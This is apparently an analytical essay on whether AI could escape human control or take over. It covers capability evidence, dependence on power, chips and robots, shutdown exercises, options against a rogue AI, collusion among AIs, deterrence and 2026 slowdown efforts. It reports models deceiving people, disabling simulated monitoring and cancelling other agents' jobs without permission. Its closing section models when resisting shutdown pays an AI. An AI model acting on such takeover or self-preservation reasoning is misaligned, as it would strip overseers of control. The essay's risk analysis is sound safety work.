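The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. These scores matter for Karnofsky's argument from numbers, in which he imagines AIs that can do anything a remote worker can. Current agents still fail on more than half of the projects, but a year earlier they failed on nearly all of them. The clients wanted the work done, so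 the scores are weak evidence of how well agents would do when someone is trying to stop them.

### What the International AI Safety Report found missing

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems could not cause a *loss of control*, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025. To cause a loss of control, AI would have to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. It would have to do all of this together over a long time in the real world.

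Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the relevant abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In laboratories, models had deceived people and disabled simulated monitoring, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they could not pass the identity checks needed to rent the machines.

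The report's finding about long tasks is the most outdated. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The vending tests and the Remote Labor Index also show agents handling longer and messier work than the report described. The report's finding that AI-written content could be as persuasive as human-written content now looks too cautious, at least for text conversations.

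Still, completing a task half the time is a low standard for a secret plan. A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of success, would work about once in a thousand attempts if any failed step ended it. An AI that could retry steps would do much better, but in a real conflict each failure might alert people.

There is less new evidence about whether AI systems can hide from overseers and survive countermeasures. The agents in the vending tests lied to suppliers and competitors, who knew far less than a developer who can read everything an agent writes. None of the persuasion, business or forecasting tests required an AI to keep running while people tried to shut it down.

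In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that AI was not yet capable enough for a loss of control, while noting that evidence of the relevant abilities was growing. Both it and Axios' September article *Here's how AI could kill us all* cite the International AI Safety Report for this, so neither is an independent check. The judgement is probably still right, more because nobody has shown that AI could hide or defend a long plan than because AI can't follow one.

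### Strategic skill compared with technical skill

AI's strategic skill has improved quickly but remains behind its technical skill. In 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for more than a century. It has no comparable result in negotiation, crisis management or forecasting. Its clearest win over human experts is in short text conversations, where its advantage depends on writing faster than they can.

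AI learns from feedback, so Barak and Edelman's distinction between strategy and work that others can judge when it is finished probably explains much of this difference. A proof gives quick feedback, as does a persuasive chat followed by an opinion survey, and a forecast of next month's news gives it fairly soon. Persuasion and forecasting are the areas of strategy where AI has caught up with experts or passed them. A campaign against a government would give an AI few examples to learn from.

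Simulations could provide more examples, but an AI trained against other AIs may learn to beat those AIs and not people. CICERO's developers faced this problem in Diplomacy, where a program that had learned only by playing itself could make moves that human allies could not understand. They kept CICERO's play close to human play by training it partly on records of human games. There are no records of people fighting an AI for control of a country.

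## Whether humans could cut off the power, chips and factories

An AI would still depend on people to build, power and repair its machines, however well it bargained or planned. How long people keep this advantage depends largely on progress towards capable robots and a chip industry that could run without people.

### What keeps an AI running

The most capable AI models run on many specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and technicians to replace failed parts. Cotra, whose forecasts Karnofsky used in the argument from numbers, has listed the work AI systems would have to take over if there were no people. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, their chips and the buildings around them. To keep multiplying, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers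 with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations.

AI systems can't yet run power plants, chip plants and other factories without people. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major sector, its output would fall to zero, just as it would have a thousand years ago. A combine harvester makes a farmer far more productive, but it can't bring in the harvest by itself.

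People could therefore stop AI by cutting off what it needs, but in an emergency, cutting the power would be far more effective than closing the chip factories. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, while one without technicians deteriorates over months. Without new chips, AI could run for years on its existing ones, although it could not grow much.

Cotra suggests three milestones for the industries that make and power AI. At *adequacy*, they could produce something without people, however slowly. At *parity*, losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. AIs that had just reached adequacy could survive a complete boycott, but their industry might be so feeble that people could still defeat them. Cotra thinks that AIs at supremacy could take over the world trivially, since every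 country would by then rely on an automated military.

### How few people an AI could manage with

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when AI systems could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems never become able to do it.

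The veto could weaken long before then. Lee accepts that an AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do all their work. The AI would then need willing workers more than experts, and people who can tighten a bolt are much easier to find than people who can repair a lithography machine. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this. But many warehouse workers and delivery drivers already take instructions from software, and they might not know or care what the software was for.

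Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, though neither Cotra nor Lee knows of a count. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing defectors. Lee doubts that it could fall that far while robots still needed help with odd jobs, because those jobs are scattered around the world. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do what the machines can't. Others have to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

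Lee describes an economy as varied as today's. An AI that only wanted to keep itself running could do without most of it, including clothing, restaurants and tourism. It would still need the chip industry, which has one of the world's most complicated supply chains.

### Robots so far

Humanoid robots could take over jobs designed for human bodies, and manufacturers are making many more of them. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but counts vary a lot. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone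 had shipped more than 40,000 by the end of June.

Few of these robots do anything that keeps AI running. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) instead estimates that over 70 per cent are in industrial and commercial use. These categories may overlap, since a robot that performs in a theme park could count as both entertainment and commercial use.

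Counterpoint estimates that manufacturers will ship roughly 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If shipments doubled every year and no robot wore out, there would be more than ten million by the end of 2033 and about a hundred million by the end of 2036. That would be enough robots to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, at about the time Cotra expects. TechNode also reports a forecast of 500,000 by 2030, which implies slower growth.

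But the robots will wear out, and Lee thinks this is one of the biggest obstacles. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow fails every week, a large fleet of robots would need another large fleet to repair it. Human hands also have many touch sensors and can adjust their grip precisely, so people can easily pick something up without crushing it. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* also lists reliability and accurate handling among the remaining problems.

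Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful, but also more dangerous. RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, warns that a software update could one day make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. It adds that existing safety practices for robots could reduce this risk if manufacturers applied them properly.

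Lee's experience with delivery robots is a reason to expect slower progress. Six years before the interview, Lee watched Starship's small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus, and they already worked well. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. A hostile AI might not care about profit, but it would have to use whatever robots companies had found worth building.

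Factories already use far more robots of simpler kinds. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* cites industry figures of 4.66 million in operation, with 542,000 installed in 2024. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheap, specialised machines and paying people to supply them with parts and repair them. Such factories could become 99 per cent automated and still stop if the people left.

### The knowledge inside chip factories

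Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left all the machines and textbooks behind. It might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, know details such as which setting on a particular machine prevents a particular fault. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, learned from experience and hard to write down.

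Cotra expects AI to get past this in one of two ways. Companies could train it on the work of chip engineers, because demand for chips is rising faster than TSMC can expand and there are too few trained staff to build factories elsewhere. Or AI could become good enough at learning to start with textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee replies that chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and that the remaining staff handle broken machines and unexpected problems.

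Lee seems right about the difficulty, and trial and error would be slow. A wafer takes around three months to go through an advanced factory, so an AI that changed an early step might wait weeks to find out whether the change worked. Cotra is probably right about the incentive. Neither knows how much of TSMC's work people still do, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs each year.

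An AI that could build the microscopic self-copying machines that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might not need chip factories or humanoid robots. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, but Lee thinks the machines could take decades to develop.

### RAND's study of human extinction

An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own power stations would soon shut down too. A three-person team at RAND identified this as one of the obstacles in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team hypothesized at the start that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

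They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves.
- **Climate change.** People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. Industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave them nowhere to go.

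So the team could not rule out two of the three threats, which counts against its hypothesis. Vermeer stresses that either would be immensely hard to carry out. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, people who would help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would rely on human help at the start, but would have to complete the extinction after its helpers were dead.

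The Existential Risk Observatory replied that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had secured lasting control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, so it would not need to be able to survive without people until long after it had won.

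This is a good reason not to treat the study as reassurance about takeover, which it did not examine. But the AI would still have to win control. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could bomb other cities. An AI would need a comparable threat, and would then have to make people obey for as long as it depended on them.

Later events in the Netherlands show how hard it can be to withdraw that obedience. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the approaching Allied armies. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities. This contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. The strikers had leverage, but the occupiers could replace the workers they needed most and make civilians suffer for the strike. Allied armies ended the occupation the following May, but if an AI controlled the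 whole world, there would be no outside army to help.

### What it takes to use an off switch

Anyone with access to a known AI on a known computer can switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that shutdown becomes difficult when the danger extends beyond one machine, because people then have to notice the danger, find the systems responsible, have the authority to stop them and accept the consequences.

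RAND has explored how US officials might manage this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's national security advisers and were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water supplies and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

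Everyone could see that there had been an attack, but nobody knew at first who was behind it, and the right response depended on the answer. Participants wanted to prepare for war, including around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but to work with China immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automatic limits can stop a system at a warning sign, before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

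Participants also had no list of what to unplug. They used the government's general list of critical industries instead, which didn't show which equipment was most at risk. Governments could make the largest AI systems easier to find by tracking advanced chips, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. This would work best for AI that needs a big data centre, and less well for smaller models that can run on ordinary equipment.

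The participants thought the US government had little ability to carry out a targeted shutdown even if it knew what to target. Private companies own most of the systems, and some of the robots come from foreign manufacturers. Participants suggested building physical switches into such machines, in case the attackers had compromised the software, but some worried about security and civil rights. The participants also didn't know how much harm their emergency measures would do.

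The exercises lasted only two hours each, and their story began after the AI had spread, so they are better evidence of poor preparation than of how a real crisis would end. Governments can act quickly when they feel threatened and have only a few companies to deal with. During mass protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government had nearly all the country's internet connections cut within hours and kept them off for about five days. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million.

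### The cost of a shutdown

Nobody has had to switch off an AI on which a whole country depended, but accidents give some idea of how disruptive that would be. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many organisations coped by returning to paper until technicians had repaired the machines.

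People can fall back on paper only while someone remembers how to do the job without the computer, so gradually delegating work to AI would make cutting it off more disruptive, even if people still owned every power station. Backup systems would help, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these have to be independent of whatever has failed. If a hospital's backup runs on another copy of the same model, people may have to switch that off too.

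A shutdown can also come too late. If an AI has persuaded a company to build something dangerous, switching off the AI does not dismantle what the company built. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between stopping a machine and stopping the larger process it contributes to.

### Options once an AI has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) later examined what the United States could do alone, and quickly, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and could survive without human maintainers. Vermeer found no reliable way to stop it.

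The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take very roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside, but nobody can know how well without trying it. The power grid might suffer more than the data centres, leaving people without the electricity and communications they would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

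Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but nobody can do it from a single place. Its designers built it to keep working after losing many connections. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and networks exchange traffic at over a thousand sites. A shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but people would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise this without the internet.

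Vermeer thinks a third option, using specialised AI against the rogue one, is more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete it. The second kind might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too. It would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever it could find.

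Vermeer leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres because this would not work against an AI spread across the world, but notes that it would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if people knew where the targets were. The bleak findings therefore apply to a late stage, when the AI is everywhere and no longer needs people. Cotra's point about output falling by 100 per cent suggests that no AI is close to managing without people. An AI that had spread but still needed people to run the power stations could do great harm, but people would have time to find it and cut it off region by region, if they could withstand the damage this caused.

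*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a more hopeful RAND paper, proposes protecting essential infrastructure so well that even a superintelligence could not damage it. It observes that this would also protect against people who used a superintelligence to seize power, whereas making AI obey its owners would not. Protecting every water system and power station this well would be very hard, but some of the simplest measures, such as manual controls and staff who know how to use them, don't depend on having better software than the attacker.

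## Whether humans or AIs would act as one side

A conflict between humans and AIs might not have two united sides, because people have always fought among themselves and AIs might do the same. A water company can restore its manual controls on its own, but cutting off an AI that runs in many countries would require governments that distrust one another to cooperate. It would be far harder if every other AI resisted too.

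### Many AIs instead of one

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services rather than a single superintelligence. Each service would have a limited job, such as designing a chip, checking another system's work or developing new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could do, but no single system would need long-term goals or control over the rest. People could ask several systems for a plan and have others look for flaws in it. Drexler thought such systems would struggle to collude if they differed in design, knowledge and role and had few ways to communicate.

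Companies now sell many AI services, much as Drexler expected, but a large share of them run on a few general models, so the system that checks a plan may be a copy of the one that wrote it.

Other people hope that competition among AIs would protect humans. If several companies and governments each have powerful AIs, an AI that tried to seize control would threaten all the others, which would have reason to stop it. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that a balance among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs have more in common with one another than with humans. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are, and what they control, compared with humans. The AIs that people asked for help might side with the other AIs against them.

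Rivals can make agreements at someone else's expense while still competing with each other. The European powers competed for African territory, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming it without inviting any African rulers.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Lukas Finnveden expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. GideonF replied that one of them might do better by changing sides. Three AIs that shared everything equally would get a third each, whereas humans could offer 80 per cent to an AI that defeated the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither check nor enforce such a deal, since the AI could rig any tool it gave them to do so. The AIs would have a similar problem with one another, because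 each would have to trust the rest not to turn on it after they had won. They might solve it more easily than people could if they could inspect each other's programs.

### How well AIs work together now

Current AIs often cooperate badly even when nobody tries to divide them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

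The teams mostly chose to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On the second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. More capable models therefore did not consistently make safer teams.

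In the sepsis task, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and often no agent tested the finished program on real data. Agents that noticed untreated patients were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the difference in safety. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Results improved most when the manager wrote a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety.

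*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had a separate Claude Opus 5 agent, the group achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent when a single Opus 5 agent served everyone. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run.

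These findings make it hard to believe that thousands of today's AIs would spontaneously act as one side. They are much weaker evidence about AIs that shared an aim, because the agents in *Worse Together* served people who wanted different things. The teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues did share a task, but they neglected safety while completing it, which is not reassuring.

Simple instructions also fixed many of the failures. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. An AI planning a takeover could give its copies similar instructions. Paliskara and colleagues also note that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its result on the equations of fluid flow, and that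 a swarm of agents had taken over a public wiki.

Diffusion of responsibility could even help a conspiracy. Honest AIs would expose a dishonest one only if they reported problems outside their own jobs, and the agents in the sepsis task often failed to do that.

Copies of one model may also act alike without any plan. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI drivers who received the same traffic forecast reacted the same way and stayed off the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged journeys of under an hour, but no AI agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services. When all nine had the same information, they tended to make the same choice and left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced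 the waste.

If one copy of an AI concluded that it was time for an uprising, many others might conclude the same at the same moment without communicating. But they might also all target the same power station and leave the others running. An uprising would require the copies to divide up the work, so they would need some way to choose different tasks, even if only a random number.

### How rivalry weakens and restrains people

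Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" among people who expect that the first country to have sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all the others. They assume the winner will be able to control its AI. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry, and will probably fear a rival's AI more than their own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials who feared losing such a race might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of their AI. By comparison, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

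Rivalry between countries could also keep people from responding to an attack. A government that switched off the AI running its factories and defences would be vulnerable to any neighbour that kept its own running. In RAND's exercise about an attack on Los Angeles, the right response depended on whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, and a clever AI would try to stop people from finding out.

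But rivals also watch one another, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this could restrain whoever is ahead. Suppose one state is close to building a superintelligence. Every other state would be in danger if it lost control of the AI and at its mercy if it kept control, so they have reason to sabotage the project either way. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

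Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly drastic steps that a state could take against a rival's AI project. It might start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training of its AI. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers, cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would offer some protection from missiles, but they would take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of such attacks already acts as a deterrent. They want states to make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each step, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

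The proposal turns human disunity into an advantage, because if the whole world had a single AI project, nobody outside it would have both the means and the motive to stop it. The threat of sabotage deters governments but would not necessarily deter an AI, so the proposal has to work before the AI escapes. It also depends on rivals noticing the danger in time. From outside, a data centre automating AI research may look much like one serving customers, whereas a missile launch is easy to see.

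The deterrent also conflicts with security, because it works only if rivals can break into a project, while protecting an AI from theft means keeping intruders out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could formally agree not to fortify their data centres. That might preserve the deterrent, but it would also make the AI easier for criminals to steal.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues expected a voluntary halt to fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. Nobody has tried a halt, but in 2026 people in the AI industry tried several times to prepare for a slower pace.

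In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked for the means to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

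*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. President Trump objected that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Even so, the United States and China took a small step together that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

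In that essay, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a law that would require outside testing and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Competitors can evidently agree on a statement within hours, but they have asked for legislation because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to another. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

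Anthropic unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway.

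The AI Futures Project's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. For the same reason, the company may lose less ground to its rivals than six weeks suggests.

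Waiting after every new model would achieve more, because it would slow each turn of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would postpone full automation by about two weeks if the company kept waiting after each model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not an independent check on Lifland's estimates.

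Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. American companies do not have a lead of many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research immediately to show China that it was serious about an agreement, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

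So in 2026 there was quick agreement in words but very small delays in practice. That record is a poor guide to how people would behave after an obvious attack. Britain and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but became allies within weeks of Germany invading the Soviet Union in 1941. An AI that attacked openly might unite its opponents just as fast, so it would have good reason to stay hidden or work through one human faction.

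### Whether defenders with AI would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people could defend themselves without acting as one side, as long as many of them had good technology. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI infects nearly everyone with a quietly spreading biological weapon in 2030, then sends drones to kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though the scenario's world has cured cancer by 2029.

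Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut the remaining spread to a third, and modest improvements to the immune system could reduce it by a further third. Together these would divide transmission by 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so even measles would stop spreading or come close to it. The calculation assumes that people adopt these defences nearly everywhere and that each works as well in combination as alone.

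Buterin argues that defenders would not have to win outright, because an AI that already held a powerful position would hesitate to risk it on an attack that might partly fail. He expects software to favour defenders in the end, because a developer with a good enough AI could find every serious flaw before releasing a program. He also wants people to protect themselves against persuasion with loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices. All of this requires that local authorities control their own security, that the leading AI cannot disable every defence at once, and that it has not convinced people that they don't need to defend themselves.

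Kokotajlo agrees that a capable, friendly AI could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack. His main reply is that such an AI might not exist. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the misaligned AIs use their lead to drive rival companies out of business or take them over. Those AIs would then be in charge of inventing the defences, and could do the important ones badly. Kokotajlo also fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by longer than that.

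Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of an intelligence explosion, answered that six months matters less if it takes years to build the physical means for a takeover. He also suggested that a company could catch an AI that was holding back by asking both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant. He argued that the public would like OpenAI to adopt stronger checks on its own power but can't agree on whether the company's failure to do so is sinister.

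The disagreement is therefore mostly about who would have the second-best AI and whose side it would be on. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's dislike of relying on one dominant AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his organisation now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would help less if the companies' AIs behaved alike. Another participant in the discussion, abramdemski, pointed out that this might happen even with hundreds of developers if they used similar methods and data.

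Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic than Buterin about the offence-defence balance. A new virus can spread while researchers are still working on a vaccine. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. Browsers such as Chrome are safer because they receive frequent updates.

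In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts that an attacker would find plenty of software flaws in the short term if it alone had a superintelligent AI to look for them. He expects the advantage to pass to defenders once developers use similar tools to check programs before release. This would help less with the old programs that run many power and water systems, whose owners may be unable to install a fix even when one exists.

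An attacker can choose which systems to target and, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed. An AI preparing for a single large attack could also save the flaws it found for that attack, so people might see no sign of them beforehand.

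## Whether a stronger AI would seize, trade or share

An AI that had secretly collected enough exploitable software flaws to win a war would still have to decide whether the war was worth fighting. Powerful countries often trade with weaker neighbours instead of conquering them, because war is expensive and can ruin whatever the winner wanted. If the same holds for AI, people could do well without being able to defeat it, but only if they offered it more than it could get by force and both sides kept their promises.

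### Barnett's case for trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett compares two plans for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could attack humanity and take everything, or it could get rich within the law and buy paperclips. An attack would use up resources that could have gone into paperclips, and the AI might lose everything unless victory was certain. Barnett also argues that if people are easy to defeat, they pose little threat, so the AI gains little by defeating them.

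Critics reply that an AI could gain far more from a war than it lost. An AI that expected to build structures around the sun to collect its energy might accept a war that set it back 50 years. Even weak humans could threaten it by building another AI with different goals. The AI's advantage might also be temporary, because people could use AI to make rapid progress on alignment. A misaligned AI would then have to act quickly, and it is hard to negotiate a large transfer of power in a short time. Barnett accepts that sudden shifts in power are a problem, and suggests giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt.

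The amount an AI could gain by seizing control is a good answer to Barnett's point about cost, but not to the point about risk, because an AI that expects more from the future also has more to lose if its attack fails.

### When fighting pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period. If it cooperates, there is a fixed chance in every period that people will shut it down for good. If it fights, it pays a cost once and nobody can ever shut it down. Suppose the AI values a reward one period away at 99 per cent of a reward now, and the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent per period. Then:

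1. Cooperating is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 units.
2. Fighting is worth 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 99 units, minus the cost of the fight.
3. Fighting therefore pays if it costs less than 48.75 units.

A less patient AI, which valued the next period's reward at 90 per cent of the current one's and faced a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, would fight only if the cost was below about 3.7 units.

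Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the result depends heavily on this. If the patient AI had only an even chance of success, and failure meant shutdown, fighting would be worth at most 49.5 units even at no cost, and the AI would do better by cooperating. The result depends just as much on the danger of shutdown while cooperating. If that danger fell to 0.1 per cent per period, cooperating would be worth about 91 units, and a fight that was sure to succeed would be better only if it cost less than about 8 units.

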